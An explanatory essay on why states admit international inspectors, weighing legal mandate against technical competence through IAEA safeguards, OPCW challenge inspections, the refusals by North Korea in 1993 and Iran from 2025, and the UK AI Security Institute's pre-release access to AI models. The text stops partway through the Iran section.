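# Why states accept international inspectors: technical competence and legal mandate

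## What authority an inspection body needs

International inspection bodies check whether states, and the companies and plants within them, follow rules they have agreed on. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors count, sample and watch nuclear material to detect diversion to weapons. Other bodies inspect chemical plants, civil aviation authorities, merchant ships and banks. Most gain access both because a treaty obliges the state to admit them and because the people they visit respect their technical work, though some rely on only one of these.

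In November 2026 Iran was still keeping IAEA inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel had bombed in June 2025, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Yet Iran's safeguards agreement with the agency obliges it to let them in.

Two months earlier, Washington had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute is a respected testing body but has no legal power over American developers. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Washington reversed the policy in October and that a British minister announced the institute would see the leading models before release.

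### Terms

An *inspection body* is an organisation that examines sites, materials, records or systems on behalf of several states and reports what it finds. The party it inspects, whether a state, a company or a single plant, is the *host*. *Verification* means establishing whether a party is keeping to an agreed rule, which is narrower than looking for danger. For example, an inspector who accounts for all of a reactor's uranium has verified that the host diverted none of it, even if the reactor is badly run.

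An inspection body's *mandate* is the legal text that sets out what it may inspect, when, and what the host must do to help. The core of the IAEA's mandate is its safeguards agreement with each state. *Safeguards* is the agency's word for its accounting, inspection and surveillance of nuclear material. Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable mandate. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it sees models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute is a national body, but the models it tests belong to foreign companies, so, like an international inspectorate, it depends on parties outside its own country's jurisdiction to give it access.

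*Technical competence* is an inspection body's demonstrated ability to detect violations without raising many false alarms. Its two measures are the *detection probability*, the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists, and the *false alarm rate*, the chance that it reports a violation where there is none.

People tend to underrate false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 hosts are cheating, an inspectorate with a 90% detection rate will catch nine of them. If it also wrongly accuses 5% of the 990 honest hosts, it will raise about 50 false alarms, and only some 15% of its accusations will be true. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about one false alarm, and nine in ten accusations would be true. These figures are invented, but they show how a government could reasonably disbelieve an inspectorate with excellent instruments. The word "shown" in the definition also matters,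 because outsiders cannot estimate either rate if they have not seen the body's record.

### Access, findings and consequences

Hosts and other states can accept or refuse three things: *access*, which is the visit itself; *findings*, which are the conclusions inspectors draw; and *consequences*, which follow from those conclusions and may include a repair order, a sanction or a delayed product launch. The phrase "accepting inspectors" does not distinguish between them. A state can grant full access and then dispute the laboratory result, or accept the result and ignore the penalty.

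Iran's refusal of access did not stop the IAEA from reporting, but it limited the questions the agency could answer. On 27 October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the agency had identified no activity to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). Iran was still blocking inspectors from most of its nuclear sites, and Grossi also said the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, including 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The finding undercut President Trump's stated case for the war he began in February, but it did not settle the consequences, and he had said repeatedly that he was weighing further strikes.

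An inspection body needs authority with several audiences. The host state usually decides whether inspectors get in, every other government judges the findings for itself, and consequences depend on whoever has the means to impose them. A body may therefore have enough authority with one audience and none with another.

### Being in authority and being an authority

A harbour master is *in authority*. Captains follow the harbour master's instructions because of the office, and would do so even if the person holding it were mediocre. An old fisherman who knows the sandbanks is *an authority*, and captains who follow his advice do so because they believe it is right.

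Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021), in *The heart of bureaucratic power*, apply the distinction between being in authority and being an authority to international organisations. States place a body in authority when they approve rules that formally subordinate them to it and give it tasks and powers. They make it an authority through their behaviour, which requires no formal act. Liese and colleagues relate this distinction to the one between *de jure authority*, which states formally grant by treaty, resolution or statute, and *de facto authority*, which a body has when those it addresses defer to it in practice. When states delegate authority, they promise to defer in future, but they do not always keep that promise. In November 2026, for example, the IAEA had de jure authority over Iran's bombed sites but no de facto authority there. Iran reaffirmed its commitment to its "safeguards obligations"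 but refused to proceed under threat of attack, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

The two pairs overlap, but "de jure" and "de facto" separate what states have signed from what they do, whereas "in authority" and "an authority" concern why they do it. A government that admits inspectors on time because a treaty requires it, but privately thinks them incompetent, defers in practice to a body that is in authority but that it does not consider an authority. Deference based on a belief in someone's knowledge is usually called *expert authority*. It depends on who is deferring as well as on the body itself, and in Liese and colleagues' survey of ministries in 121 countries, officials differed widely over the expert authority of the same organisation.

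Liese and colleagues also follow Hannah Arendt in separating authority from coercion and persuasion. A government that lets inspectors in because it fears sanctions is yielding to coercion. If its own scientists rework the measurements and reach the same result, it has been persuaded by the evidence. An inspection body has authority when the government accepts its result because it trusts the people who produced it. These three are hard for researchers to tell apart because they look the same from outside.

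### Where authority comes from

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue that international organisations have power of their own because they are bureaucracies. International relations theorists had long treated them as machinery that states build and operate. Following Max Weber, Barnett and Finnemore call the source of this power rational-legal authority, meaning that people defer to general, impersonal rules and to the offices that apply them. These offices also create categories that shape how everyone else thinks, such as "refugee". An inspectorate does something similar when it decides which discrepancies in a plant's books count as anomalies. Barnett and Finnemore add that the same attachment to rules can leave an organisation so obsessed with procedure that it neglects its mission. Inspectors could,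 for example, audit every declared plant perfectly and miss an undeclared one nearby.

In their later book *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore distinguish four kinds of authority:

- rational-legal authority, which comes from working by impersonal rules and procedures;
- delegated authority, which states lend to a body for a particular task;
- moral authority, which comes from standing for a widely shared principle and not for any one government's interest;
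- expert authority, which comes from specialised knowledge.

An IAEA inspector at a plant gate can draw on four kinds of authority. Her procedural authority comes from following written rules, her delegated authority from the rights in a safeguards agreement, her moral authority from the goal of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and her expert authority from the laboratories that support her. Only delegated authority legally obliges the host state to let her in, though the other kinds give it reasons to do so. A state can revoke the authority it has delegated by a formal act on a known date, while expert authority can erode through repeated mistakes without anyone deciding to withdraw it.

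Many inspection bodies have both delegated and expert authority, because states appointed them for what they know. The political scientist Michael Zürn calls this *politically assigned epistemic authority*. In his theory, a political authority makes decisions that bind others, while an epistemic authority offers interpretations that others adopt because they think it knowledgeable and non-partisan. Epistemic authority becomes politically assigned when political institutions formally give a body the role of offering such interpretations. One example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up to assess climate science.

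An inspection body's authority depends partly on who appoints it. Britain's government appointed the AI Security Institute to know about AI models, but that appointment placed no duty on a company in San Francisco or on the White House.

International organisations are often tiny and have few resources, yet states with armies and vast economies follow them. Zürn (2020), in *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority*, explains this with the idea of *reflexive authority*. States defer to an organisation because they know their own knowledge is limited, but they continue to monitor its credentials and record. They do not rework each of its judgements, because that would take too much effort. The organisation mostly makes requests, whereas an older kind of authority would give commands.

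Technical competence convincingly explains how governments treat inspection findings. No government can send its own team into every foreign plant, so it has to decide whose reports to trust. Competence explains access less well. If a treaty gives an inspector the right to enter, the host must admit her whatever it thinks of her technical skill.

### Do states defer to those who know better?

Pouliot (2020), in *Global governance in the age of epistemic authority*, doubts that states defer to international organisations because the organisations know better. He argues that epistemic authority has many gaps and that politics often overrides rationality. He also cannot see how requests could produce a lasting hierarchy when the authority behind them is so fluid and easy to contest. In his view, much of what holds global governance together is inherited practice, which rests more on tradition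 than on reasoned justification. Zürn, restating the objection, adds that Pouliot points to stubbornly held moral convictions and the lack of a common framework for judging knowledge, and that he gives equal weight to hierarchies based on coercion.

Of these points, the missing framework would harm inspectors' work the most, because a better laboratory will not resolve a disagreement between two governments about what counts as evidence.

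Zürn replies that states often question particular requests, but hardly ever the body of knowledge behind them. He concedes more on coercion. Some international bodies have a recognised right to go beyond requests: the Security Council can impose sanctions, the International Monetary Fund can attach conditions to its loans, and the World Trade Organization can demand compensation. But they have no coercive means of their own, so they depend on the resources of the most powerful states to use these rights. Zürn accepts that such bodies are, to a significant extent, tools that stronger states use to control weaker ones.

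Zürn also describes how a body can put indirect pressure on an actor that does not recognise its authority, through others that do. Rating agencies cannot order a finance ministry to act, but investors act on their ratings. In Zürn's account, this is how the agencies got Greece, and later Italy, to accept austerity policies.

The two refusals of autumn 2026 give limited support to Zürn's claim about knowledge. Iran cited the threat of military attack. Mint reports that a US official quoted by Politico said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Neither explanation involved poor technical work by the inspectors. But the refusals also present a difficulty for Zürn, because they show that a government can shut inspectors out without disputing their knowledge, much as Pouliot would expect. The two cases are a poor guide to how often this happens,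 because the news covers refusals but not routine visits.

The indirect route seems the most valuable part of the reply. Inspectors' findings can harm a host that doesn't believe them, provided that its insurers, lenders, customers or allies do. Pouliot could fairly answer that the host is then yielding to pressure rather than knowledge, but the pressure exists only because others trust the inspectors. An inspectorate without a mandate may therefore have less need to convince the host than to convince those the host depends on.

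### The question in testable form

If a legal mandate gets inspectors admitted, states with a legal duty to admit them should do so more often than comparable states without one. The difference should be clearest when the visit is unwelcome, since a state with nothing to hide may admit inspectors either way. If competence makes findings credible, governments should accept even findings that hurt them when the inspection body has a good detection record and few false alarms, and they should doubt a body with a bad record even if it has full legal rights. Both comparisons are harder to interpret when states differ in power, because a weak state may admit inspectors, and claim to believe them, only because a strong one is watching. The most informative cases are therefore those in which the host could have refused without serious consequences.

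Competence and a legal mandate can each help to produce the other, largely depending on which comes first. Competence has helped to produce a mandate if host states first admitted inspectors voluntarily, came to trust their work, and for that reason made admission a legal duty. A mandate has helped to produce competence if the legal right came first and years of visits gave inspectors the practice and data that made their findings credible. For any inspection regime, one can also ask which of the two secures access and which secures belief in the findings.

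## How a treaty gives inspectors the right of entry

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). A government consents once, when it brings a safeguards agreement into force, and the agency relies on that consent for decades of visits rather than negotiating entry each time.

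*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) distinguishes consent to inspection from an ordinary treaty promise. A state that renounces nuclear weapons makes a commitment about its own behaviour. When it also authorises an international body to check that behaviour, it delegates authority. Bradley and Kelley describe delegation as a chain that runs from citizens to a legislature, then to a government, from several governments to an international body, and finally to that body's staff in the field. Inspectors are at the end of this chain and have only the powers passed down to them through it.

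### The IAEA's statute

Article XII of the IAEA's statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, gives inspectors very broad powers. They have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the material or equipment under safeguards. But these powers apply only to projects that the agency supports and to arrangements whose parties have asked for safeguards, so a state can be a member of the IAEA for years without admitting an inspector.

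The host state has the most control at this stage because it decides whether to ask for safeguards at all. After it asks, the agency must still consult it before designating inspectors, and the host state may send officials to accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay them.

Article XII also requires inspectors to report any violation to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the group of member governments that oversees the agency. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for materials back. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights, but the statute does not authorize entry by force.

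### The safeguards agreement

Most states request safeguards through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept them. The template for their agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's Board asked the director general to base negotiations on this text. Each state's obligations come from its own agreement, not from this text.

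Under a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or anywhere else under its control. The agency has both the right and the obligation to apply these safeguards, so it cannot quietly excuse a friendly government from them. The agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT, and neither side can amend it alone.

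Safeguards do not cover uranium mining or ore processing, and a state can withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that its treaties permit, such as a submarine reactor, after making an arrangement with the agency. The state also runs its own system of accounting for nuclear material, which the agency checks with independent measurements but does not replace.

The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises have no duty to accept comprehensive safeguards, and their agreements leave them far more control. Under Britain's agreement (UK government, 2018), it gives the agency a list of facilities and can remove any of them at any time for national security reasons, with advance notice.

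### From the agreement to the plant

The state and the agency settle how inspectors enter each site in a further document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, because an undertaking about "all nuclear material" does not specify this. The general part covers practical matters, and the template from the IAEA (1974) starts with the channels the two sides will use to write to each other.

The host first sends the agency design information for each facility. The agency uses this to define *material balance areas*, zones in which it can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays, and to pick *strategic points*, the places where measurements and surveillance will together give it the information it needs. The results go into the Subsidiary Arrangements. From then on, although the host's promise covers the whole country, inspectors on a routine visit have access only to the strategic points and the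 records.

The host state must agree to the arrangements, but it gains little by delaying them. The two sides are supposed to finish within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force, and the agency may start work in the meantime. Until the arrangements specify the strategic points, inspectors checking the state's initial report can go to any location where that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material, which is wider access than the finished arrangements would give them.

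INFCIRC/153 also caps the amount of routine inspection. The caps depend on the *effective kilogram*, a unit that weights material by its usefulness for a bomb. For plutonium, it is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction. If all 440 kg of uranium that the IAEA could not account for in Iran were enriched to 60%, it would equal 440 × 0.6², or about 158 effective kilograms. The same weight of reactor fuel enriched to 4% would equal about 0.7.

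A facility with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. For a larger reactor, the ceiling is 50 inspector-days a year, a sixth of a 300-day "man-year". At plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling is at least 450 inspector-days. Within these limits, the agency must keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards.

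### The host's veto over individuals

The host state can reject any individual inspector. The director general sends the government each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the government has 30 days to say whether it accepts. If it later objects to an inspector it had accepted, the director general must withdraw that inspector immediately. The text puts no conditions on these objections. The matter goes to the Board only if a state refuses repeatedly and the refusals would impede inspections.

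A government's veto over individual inspectors affects competence as well as access, because the government can use it to remove the people who know its plants best. But states probably wouldn't have agreed to give up the veto, since an inspector learns industrial secrets and may come from a rival country.

INFCIRC/153 also requires the host state to issue visas "as quickly as possible", but it sets no deadline. The host's officials can accompany the inspectors inside the plant. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the staff, so they have to ask the operator to open a valve, for example.

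### Routine and special inspections

Inspectors make *ad hoc* inspections to check a state's initial report, any changes since, and material crossing its borders. They then make *routine* inspections to compare the plant's reports with its records and with the material itself. The agency usually announces both kinds, naming the inspectors and the facilities, but it may make some routine visits at random and without notice.

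A *special* inspection goes beyond this programme. The agency can seek one if it considers the state's information, including the state's explanations and the results of routine visits, inadequate for the agency to do its job. It may then ask for extra visits, or for access to places and information outside the strategic points.

The legal right is weaker here because the agency must first consult the state and obtains the additional access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can ask the Board to consider the question, and either side can take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. To prevent a government from using this procedure to stall, the Board can declare an action essential and urgent and call on the state to take it without delay, whatever stage the dispute has reached.

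A state can still refuse to let inspectors in. The Board may then find that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, and report this to the Security Council. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration. So the agreement gives the state several ways to dispute a special inspection, but no lawful way to block one indefinitely.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

A plant that a state never declared has no strategic points for inspectors to visit. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1998), or INFCIRC/540, expands what a state must declare and where inspectors can go. The Board approved it in 1997 to strengthen the search for undeclared activities. A state must consent to a protocol separately. One with a comprehensive agreement may decline, but if it concludes a protocol, it must accept all the measures in the model, whereas nuclear-weapon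 states can choose among them.

Under the IAEA's model text, the state must describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. It must also declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research even where no nuclear material is involved, its plans for the next ten years, and the manufacture of items such as rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The state must submit most of this within 180 days and update it by 15 May each year.

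Visits under the protocol are called *complementary access*. Inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site, and to declared uranium mines and stockpiles, to check that nothing undeclared is there. They can visit declared research and manufacturing locations, such as a centrifuge workshop, only to resolve a question or inconsistency. For the same purpose, they can name a location the state never declared and take environmental samples there, for instance by wiping dust from surfaces. The agency may not verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to choose which visits to make.

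The notice periods are short, as a comparison with those in INFCIRC/153 makes clear:

| Visit | Minimum notice to the state |
|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection to check the initial report or later changes | One week |
| Ad hoc inspection of material entering or leaving the country | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection of larger plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and of sealed stores of such material | 24 hours |
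| Other routine inspection | One week |
| Unannounced routine inspection | None |
| Special inspection | As promptly as possible after consultation |
| Complementary access | 24 hours |
| Complementary access to a place on a site, during another inspection there | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |

An inspector who is already at a reactor can ask to see the building next door on two hours' notice, which leaves little time to empty it.

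Under the protocol, an inspector's designation also stands unless the state rejects her within three months, whereas INFCIRC/153 requires the state to accept her first. The state must issue her a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within a month of the request.

Host states keep several protections. They can ask for *managed access*, meaning restrictions that protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help others build weapons, but these restrictions must not stop the agency from establishing that nothing undeclared is present. The agency must give its reasons in writing, come during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and let the state explain an inconsistency before drawing conclusions. If a state is "unable" to provide access to a research or manufacturing location, or to one it never declared, it may try to satisfy the agency by other means.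 For an undeclared location, these can include letting the agency take samples at an adjacent location. The word "unable" matters a great deal because the state is the first to judge whether it applies.

A treaty binds the state, but the building to be inspected may belong to a company, so governments need domestic law to pass the obligation on. Under the US Code, the federal government must issue a written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of a location in the United States before inspectors can have complementary access to it.

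### Declarations and routine inspections of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, itself requires member states to admit inspectors, so a state accepts them by joining. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states must first declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. They must also declare industrial facilities that handle chemicals on the convention's three lists, or certain unlisted organic chemicals, above set amounts. Article IV of the convention subjects every place where a state stores or destroys chemical weapons to systematic inspection and monitoring with instruments.

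Most chemical plants make products such as dyes or medicines, and inspectors visit them to check that states' declarations are accurate. The American Chemical Society describes these routine inspections as cooperative. By its count, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections of all kinds in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. In that period it visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared. Routine inspections start from what the host state chooses to disclose, as nuclear safeguards do.

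### Challenge inspections

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, provides for challenge inspections as the remedy for false or missing declarations. Any member can request an inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory or under that member's control. It sends the request to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council, a committee of member states. The director-general checks that the request is in order and notifies the host state at least 12 hours before the inspection team is due at the point of entry.

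The inspection then goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. To stop it, at least three-quarters of all Council members must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

The Council has 41 members, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes, so 31 of them would have to vote to stop a challenge inspection. An abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed. When the Council approved a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons, 29 members voted for it, 3 voted against and 9 abstained. Even a majority of that size would be two votes short of stopping a challenge inspection.

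For a special inspection, the IAEA has to win the state's agreement or turn to its Board, while the OPCW can proceed with a challenge inspection unless a large majority votes to stop it within 12 hours. The host still has some control during the inspection. It can protect sensitive installations unrelated to the Chemical Weapons Convention, refuse an observer from the accusing state, and propose alternatives to full access. The convention's verification annex also lets it object to the perimeter that the accuser has drawn around the site. But the inspectors' report must assess how well the host cooperated, and it goes to every member state.

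### Why no state has asked for one

In 2003 the OPCW told the convention's first review conference that no state had requested a challenge inspection. None did so in the rest of the treaty's first 25 years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues (2026) write that the procedure goes unused when the violator has a powerful protector. The secretariat has nevertheless kept preparing for one. The 2003 conference asked it to report any problems in staying ready, and the OPCW (2025) was still issuing notes on its readiness 22 years later.

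The disuse of challenge inspections is puzzling because governments have suspected violations. In the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. In 2018 a US-led coalition fired missiles at Syrian facilities that it linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why the United States did not send inspectors if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them.

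Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame great-power patrons for governments' reluctance to accuse other states. A patron would struggle to find the 31 Council votes needed to block an inspection, but it can discourage a government from accusing its client. This explanation fits Syria, which Russia protected. It fits American caution over Iran much less well, since the United States was itself the strongest power in the world.

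Other parts of the procedure could deter even a strong accuser. The requesting state must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, every member will read the report. The Council can then consider charging the accuser part of the cost if it decides the request was an abuse. The accuser may also expect an accusation in return.

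Governments have also had less confrontational options than the challenge procedure. Article IX encourages them to consult first, and a state that receives a request for clarification must answer within ten days. For Syria, governments set up special fact-finding missions instead of using the challenge procedure. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the UK government accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. That request suits a battlefield, where searching one factory might establish very little.

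Syria makes it hard to believe that nobody has needed a challenge inspection because the threat of one deters cheating. Inspectors and Syrian authorities have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons there since Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), so the threat cannot have meant much to his government. The voting rule solved the problem of the Council blocking inspections, but it left each government to decide whether an accusation was worth the trouble.

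Inspectors also need money to use a right of entry. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. The director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said the organisation would pause operational activities in December. A member can therefore weaken an inspectorate by not paying its dues, even if it never refuses inspectors entry.

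### Inspections imposed by the Security Council

The UN Security Council can order a state to admit inspectors it never agreed to receive, as it did with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The order still rests indirectly on consent. Bradley and Kelley point out that by joining the United Nations, states outside the Council delegate to it the power to make decisions that bind them. Council members without a veto do the same, since the Council can act over their objections.

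Consent to the UN Charter is far more general than consent to a safeguards agreement. A state that signs a safeguards agreement has negotiated the details and knows roughly which buildings inspectors will enter. Under a Security Council resolution, other governments set the terms for one state, usually after a war or a violation, and do not accept the same inspections themselves. The inspected state cannot end the obligation by leaving an arms control treaty. The five permanent members can veto any resolution against themselves or an ally, so the Council can impose inspections only on states that none of them will protect.

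Syria came under both kinds of obligation. In 2013 it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Council adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to cooperate with the OPCW and give the organization's staff unfettered access. Ten years later, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*, the OPCW could not arrange its next round of consultations with Syria or treat the country's declaration as accurate and complete. Almost all Council members called on Syria to stop obstructing the inspectors' work.

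After Assad fell, Syria's new authorities received eight OPCW deployments at 23 sites by late 2025 and said they had given them unrestricted access, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW had information on more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. The convention, the resolution and the inspecting organisation were the same under both governments, so the host's willingness seems to have made most of the difference, although the fall of Assad also gave inspectors information they could not have had before.

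### Who does the inspecting

In most arms control mechanisms, the parties inspect each other instead of relying on a body like the IAEA or the OPCW. *Who Watches* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, each state sent its own inspectors to the other. Of the 38 mechanisms in multilateral agreements, 53% had the parties inspect each other, 26% used a body created by the treaty, and 21% used an existing outside body.

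Andersson Sundén and colleagues, working with the same database, give an example of bilateral inspection. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government had a reason to treat the other's inspectors properly because its own were in the other's country. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that bilateral inspection becomes unmanageable when many states would have to inspect each other, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

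Institutions, whether created by the treaty or brought in from outside, ran only 21% of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that Chennery and colleagues classify as challenge verifications. They conclude that institutional credibility matters most when inspections are adversarial. That may be true, but these data are not enough to establish it, because challenge provisions are concentrated in multilateral agreements, where institutions are common anyway. If all 13 were multilateral and followed the general multilateral pattern, about six would be institutional, so the result depends on a difference of about three provisions.

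These analyses came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and have not been peer reviewed. The teams disagree on the number of treaties, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues put at 33. More importantly, the database counts mechanisms written into agreements, so an unused clause counts as much as one used for thousands of visits. The categories show whom states have chosen as inspectors on paper, but not whether hosts let them in, how good they were, or whether anyone believed them.

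Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used the database to score how demanding each agreement's verification is, from 0 to 100. START I, a nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, scored highest, at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.82. They conclude that multilateral agreements produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. However, they chose the weights themselves and gave less weight to the independence of inspectors than to the number of mechanisms or the depth of access. They also gave credit for provisions on surveillance by satellites and other national means. Every clause in the database that forbids interference with such surveillance comes from a bilateral agreement, so part of the gap between bilateral and multilateral treaties results from the scoring method.

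## When states refuse inspections they agreed to

North Korea in 1993 and Iran since 2025 refused inspections they had consented to in safeguards agreements that were still in force. The two cases show what effect a mandate still has after the host state decides to break it.

### North Korea's plutonium declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. A month later, in its first report to the IAEA, it declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, roughly a hundredth of the 8 kg the agency counts as enough for one bomb. The government said operators at the Yongbyon nuclear centre had extracted it in a single run in 1990 from a small reactor's damaged fuel rods.

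Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Operators dissolve the used fuel in acid and chemically separate the plutonium, which is called reprocessing. Reprocessing leaves traces on the equipment and in the liquid waste, and inspectors sampled both.

The laboratories could date the plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is close to 2^(t/14.3) − 1, where t is the number of years since separation. That is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. A single run in 1990 should have left traces of one age, with a ratio near 10% in 1992. The laboratories found several ages, which pointed to runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Although dust from different runs can mix and give a misleading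 average age, a single run cannot produce several ages.

The plutonium in the waste at Yongbyon also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium product. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 becomes, and chemical separation does not change that share, so the two should have matched. The difference suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium it had not shown the inspectors.

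The samples contradicted the declaration, but inspectors could not tell from them whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs. To narrow the range, the agency needed to examine the rest of the waste. It suspected that two undeclared sites near the reprocessing plant held some of it, and American satellite photographs indicated that North Korea had tried to disguise them.

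### From the special inspection to the Agreed Framework

On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked North Korea for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, saying that they were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. The Board of Governors looked at satellite photographs of the sites and on 25 February declared access "essential and urgent", using the clause that stops a state from delaying an inspection through consultation or arbitration. The Board gave North Korea a month to comply.

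North Korea answered on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT. It cited a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and accused the agency of bias. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so the safeguards agreement bound North Korea until June.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council adopted resolution 825 on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to reconsider and to honour its agreement, but imposed no sanctions.

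North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal from the treaty one day before the notice period ended, after talks with American diplomats. It then claimed a special status, partly inside the treaty and partly outside. It let inspectors service cameras and check seals, which preserved what the agency already knew, but did not let them investigate its past nuclear activities.

North Korea destroyed much of the remaining evidence in the spring of 1994, when operators unloaded the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods. By measuring selected rods and knowing their positions in the core, the agency could have learned whether the fuel was original or a replacement, and so how much plutonium an earlier core could have yielded. The operators worked quickly and did not let inspectors set rods aside. Blix told the Security Council that the agency could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history this way. In June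 the Board suspended most technical aid, and North Korea left the IAEA but not the NPT.

The United States sought sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang reopened talks, and in October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. It did not have to account for its past plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete. The project never got that far, and the special inspection never took place. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its departure from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

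The mandate was more effective before the refusal than after it. Under the mandate, inspectors had entered the reprocessing plant and collected the evidence against the declaration, and the dispute reached the Security Council 51 days after Blix's request. The freeze that followed was a gain for inspectors, but the United States obtained it by offering something in return.

### Iran's refusal

Iran restricted inspections in stages. It signed an Additional Protocol but never ratified it, and applied it voluntarily until February 2021. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's workshops for centrifuge parts since then, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Iran and the agency were also in an older dispute over uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors ruled that Iran's "many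 failures" to cooperate over undeclared material since 2019 amounted to non-compliance.

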